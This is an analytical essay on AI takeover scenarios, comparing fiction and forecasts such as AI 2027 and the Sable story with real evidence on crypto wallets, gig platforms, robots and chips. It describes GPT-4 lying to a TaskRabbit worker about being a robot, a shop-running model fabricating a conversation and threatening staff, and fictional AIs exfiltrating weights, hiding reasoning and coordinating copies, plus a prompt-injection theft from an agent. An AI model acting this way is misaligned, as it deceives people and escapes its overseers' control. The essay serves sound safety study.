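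Courts can only give orders to people and companies. After the Binance theft, a court in Abu Dhabi issued a worldwide order against moving the stolen money. It binds the companies that hold some of the coins, but it cannot stop the thieves from moving coins they have the keys to.

### Wallets built for AI agents

Companies have started to give AI agents their own ways to pay. Coinbase, an American exchange, offers AgentKit, a set of tools that lets an agent hold and send cryptocurrency. Its stated reason is that "every AI Agent deserves a wallet". A 2025 standard called x402 lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. The agent needs only a wallet with money in it, not a card or an account with the seller.

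Visa and Mastercard have instead built services that let an agent shop with a person's existing card, so the bank has already checked who is paying. Google and a group of payment companies introduced the Agent Payments Protocol in 2025. Under it, the user digitally signs a mandate stating what the agent may buy, so the seller can show that somebody authorised the purchase. An escaped AI would need a person's card or signature to use these services, but only coins to use x402. However, x402 sellers have so far mostly offered data and small online services, and the stablecoins' issuer can still freeze the coins.

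Other developers are trying to remove the owner. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between two projects, ElizaOS and Oasis, that lets an agent run on sealed hardware across a decentralised network. They warn that if such an agent did harm under a pseudonym, there might be no way to identify it or switch it off. They want developers to test agents' skill with cryptocurrency before releasing them, and to build an off switch into any program an agent puts on a blockchain.

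So far, agents with wallets have been more prone to losing money than to hiding it. In 2025 an attacker fed instructions to an agent called AIxbt and got it to hand over about $100,000. Another, Lobstar Wilde, tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and there was no bank to reverse the payment.

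## Human helpers: from one person found online to gig platforms

An AI with money and rented computers still needs people, because it can't sign for a parcel, plug in a machine or appear in person at a bank. In Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario, the AI looks for one stranger it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing its vials. By the 2020s, the helper in these stories is more often hired through a gig platform.

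The novel *Daemon*, which the American software consultant Daniel Suarez also published in 2006, contains an early version of the gig-platform idea. A program left behind by a dead game designer recruits followers through online games and pays them for jobs whose purpose most of them don't know. In the 2010 sequel, the followers have public reputation scores, much like drivers on a taxi app.

In Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), people post tasks on Mechanical Turk and Prometheus's programs do them for pay. In later stories the AI is the employer. Mechanical Turk had always let programs post tasks, so Tegmark could have made Prometheus the employer too. The most likely reason for the change is that writers in the 2020s had other ways to get an AI money, such as cryptocurrency, but the AI still lacked a body and a legal name.

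*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) takes the idea of AI as an employer furthest. In one of its stories, a social taboo stops highly capable AIs from acting on people who haven't consented, so companies build closed facilities where AIs may do as they like. From inside, the AIs run businesses through human staff. The staff know that robots could do their work if the law allowed it, and they feel like rubber stamps.

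The takeover itself depends on a helper of the older kind. To gain more abilities, a social media company's AI picks out an impressionable employee at an AI company and sends him a robot with a bag of cash. He takes the money, partly out of fear, and copies the other AI's code for it. No such AI-run companies existed in 2025, but bribery of insiders was fairly common. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed its overseas support staff for the details of about 70,000 customers, though an AI company presumably guards its code better than Coinbase guarded that data.

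### What a platform adds

When Yudkowsky finished his draft in August 2006, an AI that needed someone to do physical work would have had to try chat rooms or classified advertisements. Mechanical Turk was nine months old and offered only work on a screen. Most of the sites that make hiring a stranger routine came later.

| Platform | Opened | Whom a customer can hire |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 2005; closed 30 September 2026 | People who do very small tasks on a screen |
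| TaskRabbit | 2008, as RunMyErrand | Local people for errands, repairs and furniture assembly |
| Fiverr | 2010 | Freelancers who sell fixed-price jobs online |
| Upwork | 2015, from the merger of the older sites Elance and oDesk | Freelancers, often skilled, by the hour or the project |
| RentAHuman | February 2026 | People whom AI agents can hire, online or in person |

A lone accomplice is hard to find and harder to judge. A gig platform lets the customer search by skill and place and shows how earlier customers rated each worker. It also holds the payment in escrow until the work is done, so neither side has to trust the other. If one worker refuses, the customer can pick the next on the list.

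The customer can also split a job into pieces so that no worker sees the whole. This was normal on Mechanical Turk long before people worried about AI employers. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) lists surveys, content moderation, AI training and government work among the tasks. Kauffman did these tasks full time, and she has also written that people doing such work may have worked for the US military without knowing it.

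The stories tend to leave out a drawback of splitting a job among gig workers. No worker sees the whole job, but the platform has a record of every piece under one customer's account. Blackmail over a private chat leaves no comparable record. The AI could spread the pieces over several platforms and accounts, but it would then need a separate name and means of payment for each.

### The TaskRabbit test of 2023

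The story of an AI hiring a person became famous through a safety test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, check whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. The center later published a transcript of one episode as *The TaskRabbit example*.

The obstacle was a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The testers' version of GPT-4 could not process images. In their prompt, they told the model this and named 2Captcha, a company that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, though opening an account there also meant solving one. They then told the model to hire a human to open the account, and gave it a TaskRabbit login, an email address, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown.

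GPT-4 had no browser, so it wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out by hand and typed back what the screen showed. The testers said he was "fairly forgiving" when a command was unclear.

The model wrote an accurate description of the job, offered $20 and chose a worker. Sixteen minutes after their chat began, the worker reported that the account was open. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and proposed passing the puzzle to a second copy of itself, which would not have been able to see it either. The researcher replaced that idea with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then sent the worker a screenshot, and he solved the puzzle.

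The site set another puzzle, and the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should "make up an excuse". It told him it had a vision impairment. He solved the puzzle and received five stars, a friendly review and a tip. He never learned from the chat that "Mary" was a program or that he was in an experiment.

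The login still failed because the puzzle had expired by the time the researcher relayed the worker's answer. The researcher stopped there to avoid bothering him again. According to Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*, the testers judged the model "ineffective" at copying itself and acquiring resources.

Most people heard a shorter version. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on television, including *The Daily Show*, and in the *New York Times* that GPT-4 met a CAPTCHA it couldn't solve, went to TaskRabbit and duped a human. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) compares his account with the transcript and calls it "wildly misleading". Thinking Aides' blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories* quotes a similar passage from a book by the journalist Gary Rivlin and asks how a program that couldn't pass a CAPTCHA had managed the payment. The testers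 had given it a card to pay with. Researchers shorten the episode too. The summary of *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) covers it in one sentence, which says GPT-4 "tricked a real person" by claiming a disability.

That sentence is true, and the retellings are right about the lie that frightened people. Nobody told the model to lie about being a robot, though its prompt gave it a false name, which suggested deception. The retellings are wrong about everything a takeover story would need, because people supplied the idea of hiring someone, the account, the money, the browser and the solution when the model got stuck. The test is good evidence about deception but shows little about whether GPT-4 could have found a helper by itself.

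### AI agents that post jobs

By 2026 an agent could do the researchers' part itself, and a site had opened for that purpose. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. People list their skills and hourly rates, and an agent connected to the site by software can search the profiles, post a job, choose an applicant and pay them.

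Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, two independent researchers, downloaded every listing publicly visible on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), they found 303 listings offering a total of 12,049 places, or one for every 45 registered workers. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 job ads, which is probably also a count of places rather than listings.

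Thirty-seven of the 303 listings had the status "completed", but only two of those had a worker on record. The other 35 showed no worker because a customer can close a listing by hand whether or not anybody has done the job. There may have been more completed jobs, since the download covers one day and leaves out deleted listings, but nobody seems to have published a better count. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles but doesn't give the number of finished jobs.

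Workers' accounts fit the low figure. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter earned nothing in two days on the site. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, sent proof and never heard back. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), which draws partly on reporting by the Spanish newspaper *El País*, reports that four people who signed up got no work from an AI.

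It is also unclear how many of the employers are AIs. In February, 99 listings had come in through the software channels, but a person can use those too. Several accounts did look automated, including one that posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. By October the site had 779 listings, and it labelled 676 of them as posted by humans and 72 as posted by AIs. These labels may be unreliable, since all 99 of the software-posted listings in February were labelled "human".

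A few of the jobs sound like fiction. An agent calling itself Clawdia asked for an item to be delivered to a named person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body", and got 31 applications. Semafor mentions an agent helping to run a convention that noticed the beer was low and paid someone to bring more.

Some companies that sell AI assistants have quietly hired people to finish what the software can't. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, a Bulgarian report based on CNBC's, describes three, including Duckbill and Wajo. Duckbill divides a customer's request into small tasks for its human workers and lets other developers connect their software to the same workforce. Wajo routinely pays people to make phone calls and to solve CAPTCHAs, a task GPT-4 became notorious in 2023 for getting a person to do.

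### AI shopkeepers

In a story where an AI employs people for months, the AI has to manage them as well as hire them. The best-documented trial of this began in March 2025, when Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude, Anthropic's model, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

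The business started with $1,000 and ended below $800, partly because staff talked the model into discounts and into selling metal cubes for less than they cost. The model also turned down $100 for drinks it could have bought for $15. It invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and threatened to find other people to do the restocking when a real employee corrected it. It then told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

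Anthropic repeated the trial later that year with newer models and reported that weekly losses had mostly stopped. The AI shopkeeper still handled hiring badly. When someone reported thefts, it offered a staff member a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's legal minimum. In 2026 RentAHuman's founders listed an "AI-managed laundromat" among their experiments in *RentAHuman*, a company profile on the website of their investor, Y Combinator, but they published no results there.

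All of these businesses had friendly owners who dealt with the lease, the bank and the law. An AI hiding from its owners would have to handle those itself or find someone to do so.

### Who could refuse

Gig platforms check workers far more than customers, which makes sense when the usual risk is that a worker will steal from a customer's home. RentAHuman does the same. Its workers can earn a verification badge that customers look for, but they have no reliable way to tell whether a customer is a person. According to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, the company's terms make a human client responsible for whatever an agent does. A cheated worker therefore has someone to pursue if the agent has an owner, but an escaped AI would have to invent an owner.

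Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules, such as flagging any job that asks people to create accounts or move to a private messaging app. The rules would have caught 52 of the 303 listings, and only one of the 52 was harmless. The researchers wrote the rules after reading the listings, so they would do worse on new ones, and a careful customer could reword a request to avoid them. Still, the site had not adopted even basic screening of this kind.

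Several of the flagged jobs would give an AI the verified accounts that cloud companies, exchanges and banks try to withhold. One customer offered $150 for each verified account at a financial company. Others paid a few dollars in cryptocurrency to anyone who would register at an exchange and pass its identity check. An identity check establishes that a real person opened the account, but some people will open one for a small payment.

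The worker is the last person who can refuse a task. Seventy-nine people applied for a job that involved one-time passcodes, which protect accounts from intruders, though some may not have understood what the job was. The man on TaskRabbit asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and he believed the denial.

### Easy to hire, hard to keep

People who think human helpers are the easiest of an AI's needs to meet can cite crimes committed for employers known only online. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had taken the job over the messaging app Telegram from accounts linked to Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, and had recruited others to carry it out.

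Takeover stories can now also draw on an experiment on persuasion. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, published a preprint called *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They compared AI systems with champion debaters at changing people's minds, and with professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The AIs beat the debaters and were nearly three times as effective as the canvassers.

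This is stronger evidence than a survey of opinions because the people who were persuaded gave money. But a donation is a single, legal act that most people approve of. Agreeing to handle unlabelled vials is a bigger step, and the result does not show how many people would take it. An AI doesn't need as high a success rate as a canvasser because it can talk to thousands of people at once, but each person who refuses knows about the request.

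The warehouse fire also supports the opposite view. The police arrested Earl within about a month, and a judge later sentenced him to 17 years. Helpers who will do anything for a stranger's money tend to be careless, and they have little reason to keep quiet once caught. Skilled people are harder to recruit because they understand what they are being asked to do. When the *Guardian* wanted help buying smallpox DNA in 2006, Drew Endy refused and warned people at the DNA companies.

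It is possible to recruit loyal, long-term help online. Christina Chapman of Arizona answered an online approach in 2020 and spent about three years helping North Korean programmers pose as Americans. She kept dozens of their work laptops running in her house so that employers would believe the programmers were in the United States. The scheme deceived more than 300 companies before she was caught, and in 2025 she was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. Her work took more patience than expertise, and it would have given an AI cover, the hardest need to meet without a body.

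Help with a single errand is therefore *available* in 2026, and so is help with many unconnected ones. A story is *stretched* if it needs a trained biologist to work for a year without asking what the work is for, unless the biologist believes the employer is an ordinary company. An AI might also win people over without paying them. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. They had grown attached to the model without being asked for anything, and all they did for it was write complaints.

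## 2025: networked factories and robots

An AI can hire people for errands, but to operate without them it needs machines that can do their work. Yudkowsky's stories rely on nanotechnology for this, while the best-known stories of the 2020s rely on factories and robots.

The writers seldom explain the change, so the reasons are partly guesswork. titotal and others had asked which experiments supported the claims about nanotechnology, and writers could avoid that question by using car plants instead. Robots had become more familiar, since Tesla announced a humanoid robot in August 2021 and small drones were an everyday weapon in Ukraine from 2022. Forecasters could also extrapolate from factories' output figures, building times and growth rates.

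### Companies that trade only with each other

Andrew Critch, who later co-wrote the story about the robot with the bag of cash, described a takeover by companies in his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Software that advises managers becomes so good that firms let it manage, and firms that keep human managers lose business. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another. They also trade with "precision manufacturing" firms, whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Critch calls this network the production web. It eventually needs nothing from other companies, and it uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people die out.

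No AI in this story escapes or steals anything, and no gatekeeper has an obvious moment to refuse. Critch tells it three times, changing which jobs the software takes first and how the banks respond, but competition leads to the same ending each time. Readers asked why a company would keep producing while its shareholders ran out of air. He answered that every board would want everyone to slow down, but none could risk going first.

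Software could schedule staff and set prices in 2021. The story's precision manufacturers are fictional, and its web can't become independent of people without them. In 2021, a 3D printer could make parts in plastic and some metals, but not a computer chip or its own motor.

Critch credits an earlier version, the "ascended economy", to the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who later helped write the most widely read takeover story of 2025.

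### The zones in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave dates and quantities for the factories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The scenario has two endings, and humans lose in the one called "race".

Late in 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best model is working against it. A committee from the company and the government votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model. The model designs a successor, Agent-5, which serves the model instead of the company and soon advises most senior officials in Washington. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones, where AI plans the work and officials waive the usual rules.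 Workers build the factories by following Agent-5's instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are making a million new robots a month.

In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their rival AIs with a shared one, but the rival AIs secretly design it to serve themselves. By 2030 the shared AI's factories are running out of room. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, sets them off with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

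| Need | How the AI meets it | Grade in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | OpenBrain's sales, then trillions of dollars from Wall Street | Stretched |
| Computing power | OpenBrain's own data centres, with far more chips than any company had in 2025 | Stretched |
| Human helpers | Builders who follow instructions on a phone; officials who take its advice | Available for the builders, stretched for the officials |
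| Physical production | Special economic zones that make a million robots a month | Zones available, output stretched |
| Cover | It works openly and hides only its aims | No supplier to check |

Special economic zones are the part of the scenario with the strongest basis in fact. The United Nations counted about 5,400 of them worldwide in 2019. Tesla's Shanghai factory, which the paper uses as a yardstick, is in a free-trade zone. Tesla broke ground there in January 2019 and was building cars before the end of the year. Governments can get factories built quickly, but in 2025 nobody had an AI that could plan a whole industry.

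In AI 2027, the gatekeepers are the committee, the President and the generals, and they all say yes. The scenario does not give Agent-5 the power to hypnotise people with words, and its authors think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is a fair claim about Agent-5's advice, but lobbyists don't usually get anything as big as control of the armed forces. Jones's President hands his arsenal to Colossus for much the same reason. No real government had done this by 2025.

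Nobody has made a germ like the story's biological weapon, which infects nearly everyone and then waits for a signal. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubted that such an attack would succeed. He objected that the leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everybody else's defences stand still. People in the story have cures for most diseases by 2029, and he argued that they could also detect new germs in the air and filter them out. One possible reply is that the cures come from the AI planning the attack, so it could leave a gap in the defences. Buterin's objection would be stronger if some of the story's AIs were still on the humans' side. Either way, the germ is easy to replace, since by then the AI has the drones and both armies. The robots are much harder to replace, because without them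 the AI would be killing the people it needs for maintenance.

### A million robots a month

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work in 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. Most are arms bolted to the floor that weld, lift or paint. At a million robots a month, the zones would match that total in under five months.

Humanoid robots are much rarer. The research firms Omdia and IDC counted about 13,000 and 18,000 shipped in 2025, most of them Chinese and many sold for research, teaching or shows. Makers planned to ship tens of thousands more in 2026. Few humanoids had done steady factory work. The American company Figure said its robots had done one job at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, loading more than 90,000 metal parts. *AI 2027* doesn't say that its robots are humanoid, however, and the factories in a zone would presumably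 make robots in whatever shapes were needed.

Twelve million humanoids a year, at 60 or 70 kilograms each, would weigh roughly 800,000 tonnes. In its notes, the AI Futures Project estimates that the Shanghai plant alone turns out 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so weight is not an obstacle. The difficulty is getting parts. The day after *AI 2027* appeared, China began to require export licences for some rare-earth magnets, which are used in robot motors. Later that month, Elon Musk told investors that the rule was affecting Tesla's humanoid.

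AI 2027 bases its pace of robot production on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft. Its guess is that a million superintelligences could run such a conversion about five times faster. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, a sixteenfold rise in four years. Going from the 45,000 or so industrial robots made each month in 2024 to a million a month is a 22-fold rise, which would take about four and a half years at the wartime pace and about eleven months at five times that pace. The figure for the end of 2028 therefore roughly follows from the guess of a fivefold speedup and depends on it.

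The story's later events fit less well with its own growth rate. Economic growth in the story becomes about thirty times faster, so an economy that now doubles every twenty years would double in about seven and a half months. If robot output grew at that rate from a million a month, the zones would have made fewer than 60 million robots by mid-2030, about one for every sixty workers in the world today. By that date in the story, robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and no longer need people. Either each robot does the work of a great many people, or output is doubling much faster than the story's stated rate.

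They suggest that a robot economy might one day double in weeks or less, since a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, insects double in weeks and bacteria in hours. But the car factory assembles steel, chips and tyres made in other plants, and the comparison leaves out the weight of those plants. It also produces cars, which can't build another car factory. Bacteria do copy themselves, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2006. The argument extends to an engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans, which is close to the nanotechnology he described.

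### Whether the scenario is on schedule

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion, while scores on a programming test were behind. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. The AI Futures Project also admitted a wrong prediction, since the Chinese government had not, as far as anyone could tell, merged the country's AI projects into one.

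In November METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this speed-up put real progress five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones.

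Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Technology writer Ramez Naam looked at figures that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the tasks AI completes there are much shorter than forecasts like *AI 2027* predict, and that the gap widened between June and October.

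All of this evidence is about software. The scenario's factories don't open until 2028, so nobody can check that prediction yet. If AI arrives early, the world's robot makers would be less prepared.

### Hacking the robots that already exist

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a shorter route in *Superintelligence Strategy*, under the heading "A Simple Path to Catastrophe". Several technology companies are developing humanoid robots for warehouses, factories and homes. In their scenario, a capable AI hacks these robots, makes a mixture of biological weapons, and has the robots spread it. With humanity crippled, the AI rebuilds infrastructure under its own control, taking far longer than a human lifetime. They describe this as a simplified baseline and say that other plans could be faster and rely less on robots.

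In September 2025, researchers published a flaw in robots made by Unitree, one of China's biggest robot manufacturers. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. The researchers said they had reported the flaw to Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July.

The story's robots go beyond what exists today. Probably fewer than 25,000 humanoids existed at the start of 2026, spread among laboratories, showrooms and pilot projects, and many run for only a couple of hours on a charge. The story involves future models, so this may change. The biological weapons are fictional, as they are in *AI 2027*, but here the AI doesn't have two governments' laboratories to make them in. It could hire or deceive people to spread them, so it doesn't need robots for the attack. The robots matter more afterwards, when no people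 are left to do physical work.

### What Stuxnet reached

Stuxnet is the usual proof that software can act on machinery. Security researchers discovered the computer worm in June 2010, and most attribute it to the United States and Israel. It attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran. The plant's control computers were not on the internet, so the worm travelled on USB sticks. When it reached the right controllers, it made the centrifuges spin too fast and then too slowly while replaying normal readings to the operators. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time.

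So an AI could reach a machine that has no network connection and hide what it was doing there. But the attackers behind Stuxnet knew how the plant had arranged its centrifuges, and they reportedly practised on real ones. The worm also infected about 100,000 other computers but damaged no machinery there, because it was written for one plant. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Stuxnet as an attack that only states or highly skilled teams can carry out at present, and warns that AI could let many more people carry out such attacks.

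Stuxnet also only damaged equipment. To use a plant for production, an AI would have to keep it running, which takes correct readings, fresh material and someone to clear jams. In December 2015, hackers remotely cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but technicians restored it within hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand.

Nobody counts the factories that could run entirely remotely, but there are probably very few. The Japanese company Fanuc has a plant where robots build other robots and can be left unattended for up to 30 days. People still bring in the parts, fix breakdowns and take away the goods. In 2023 the world's factories had 162 robots for every 10,000 workers.

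An AI could reach many more plants over the internet than it could run. In 2024 the security company Censys found about 145,000 industrial control systems exposed to the internet, including many that heat buildings or pump water. That is enough access for sabotage, but if an AI tried to use it for production, the plant's workers could disconnect the controls.

### Keeping the machines going without people

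Once the people are gone, an AI has to do all the work they did to keep its computers running. Electricity is the most urgent need. Coal and gas stations would stop within days or weeks without people to dig, pump and deliver the fuel. Dams and solar panels would last longer. A solar panel can work for 25 years, though the electronics that connect it to the grid often fail sooner. Replacing a large transformer can take years even now, when people staff the factories that make them.

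The AI's chips also wear out. Meta reported in 2024 that while it was training a model on 16,384 GPUs, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would have a fault each year. Many faults need only a restart, but if each one ruined a chip, half would be gone in a little over seven years. The AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* takes more than a human lifetime to rebuild, so it would need new chips long before it finished.

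Chips are probably the hardest thing on the list to make. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the most advanced ones, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. The chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and didn't begin volume production there until the end of 2024, even with experienced staff and all those suppliers. An AI could use older, simpler chips, which more companies know how to make, but it would need many more of them and more electricity.

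The machines that make these things need spare parts, and so do the robots that repair them. Bearings need special steel, and the furnaces that make the steel have linings that must be replaced. The AI could use what people left behind for a time, since there would be many unused cars, motors and warehouses, but these would supply common parts more easily than rare ones.

Mining is more automated. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron mines in Western Australia from a control room in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, although mechanics still work at the mines. Some other materials come from very few places. Most of the extremely pure quartz that chipmakers use for melting silicon comes from around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, and a hurricane closed the mines there in September 2024.

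*AI 2027* handles upkeep better than most stories because its AI doesn't attack until it has an economy of its own. The AI Futures Project expects the robot economy to depend on human mines and shipments at first. Later, millions of superintelligences find new deposits, strip-mine the seabed with robots, and build solar panels or perhaps fusion plants. The notes to this ending discuss mines and energy but not chip plants, where a shortage would be hardest to fix. In principle, an AI that waited long enough could replace everything it needed from people before it attacked. People could notice what it was doing in the meantime, so in the scenario the AI captures the governments and the media first.

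### How hard the technology is

Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, argue that this kind of question gets far too little attention. The essay appeared in a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, but the views are the writers' own. They find it plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they did all AI research. They are less sure of the usual next claim, that a huge number of brilliant AIs would have nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two later. That depends on how hard those things are to build, which few people have tried to work out.

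They propose choosing one technology, defining it exactly, and fixing some assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they think and what machines they can use. They would then estimate how long the technology would take. They could think of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that it could double in weeks. If he is right, electricity would be one of the easier things for an AI to supply once it had the robots. A similar estimate for chips would be more useful, because it would help show whether an AI could do without its human suppliers.

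Defenders of takeover stories reply that a more capable AI would find ways nobody has thought of. *AI 2027* makes a mild version of this point, comparing the writing of its later chapters to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, but it still gives dates and quantities. Denain and Ho accept some of this and respond by first considering a billion AIs that are each only as good as the top human experts. If those could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too.

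A negative answer proves less, since the cleverer ones might still manage it. How much less depends on the reason for the answer. In one of the essay's examples, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. He was right about gunpowder, and no amount of intelligence would have changed that. But in 1961 an American rocket put a satellite into orbit on solid fuel alone, because chemists had developed better mixtures than gunpowder.

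## 2025 and 2026: the AI company's own computers and the user's accounts

Clippy has to steal cryptocurrency, talk its way past a sales representative and hijack other people's machines before it has much computing power. In the stories of 2025 and 2026, the AI starts out on its developer's computing cluster, one of the largest in the world, and its users give it passwords, bank cards and permission to act in their names. AI companies were already selling agents by then, so writers no longer had to explain how an AI got access to people's accounts.

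### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell such a story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. A fictional company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours. Sable reasons in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of English, so nobody at Galvanic can read its reasoning. It uses over a trillion vectors, according to a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI in Context, a video channel, dropped the vectors from its retelling and had the AI think less, partly to keep it closer to today's AIs.

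Galvanic keeps training Sable, which shapes its thoughts so that the training leaves later copies inclined to work together, hide their abilities and follow its plan. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic releases the model to corporate customers days later, and copies working inside large companies begin to coordinate. Sable gets its own weights, an eight-terabyte file, out of Galvanic, perhaps through a corporate spy, a break-in or data hidden in ordinary file transfers. It then gains the use of 2,000 GPUs through some mixture of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted capacity.

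Sable still needs people to run the power stations and make the chips. It holds back from building a smarter successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its aims. Instead it spreads a virus that seems to cause only a mild illness but later gives people cancer. Governments and companies give the AI more computers so that it can look for cures, and robots replace lost workers. Sable becomes a superintelligence only after that, and it makes the molecular machines of Yudkowsky's earlier stories, which kill everyone who is left.

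| Need | How Sable meets it | Where the idea appeared before | Grade in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Stolen cryptocurrency, bank fraud | Clippy's thefts | Available |
| Computing power | Galvanic's cluster, then 2,000 GPUs of its own | The cluster in *AI 2027*; Clippy's cloud machines | Available, but stretched for getting the weights out |
| Human helpers | Paying customers, victims of blackmail | Blackmail in Yudkowsky's 2006 story; companies as willing hosts are mostly new | Available |
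| Physical production | A virus, then robots, then molecular machines | *AI 2027*; Yudkowsky's 2006 story | Stretched for the robots, invented for the rest |
| Cover | Reasoning that nobody can read, and work that looks like a customer's | New in this form | Stretched |

Sable's cluster was about the size of a real one. Elon Musk's company xAI said in early 2025 that it had about 200,000 GPUs at its data centre in Memphis. Renting the 2,000 H200 GPUs at $2 to $4 an hour each would cost $35 million to $70 million a year, which is less than North Korean thieves took in an average month of 2024 and about what Clippy spends every hour. Sable's weights would fill the memory of about 57 of these chips, so 2,000 of them could hold some 35 copies, each handling many jobs at once.

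Getting the weights out is harder. Sending eight terabytes over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second takes about 18 hours. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, to give its security staff a better chance of noticing a theft. An AI that hid its weights in ordinary traffic would need much longer than 18 hours to stay below such a limit.

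The corporate customers also help Sable less than they first appear to, because a business using a model from OpenAI or Anthropic normally doesn't have the weights. Its agents send each request to a data centre. An agent can reach the customer's files and accounts, but the model stays on computers where the developer, or a cloud company working with it, can switch it off. P-1, by contrast, moved into the mainframes it took over.

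Astral Codex Ten's review notes that Yudkowsky and Soares present all this only as an example, with caveats. Their lists of alternatives make the story hard to refute, because a reader who rules out bank fraud still has to rule out blackmail and stolen coins. But each alternative is less precise than Clippy's single theft, which can be checked.

### The Mac Mini

In *It All Started With a Mac Mini*, a short story published online in early 2026, the AI gets its access through one ordinary user. He is out of work, has some savings, and buys a small Apple computer to run Clawdbot, a personal agent that stays on day and night. Clawdbot was real software, since renamed OpenClaw.

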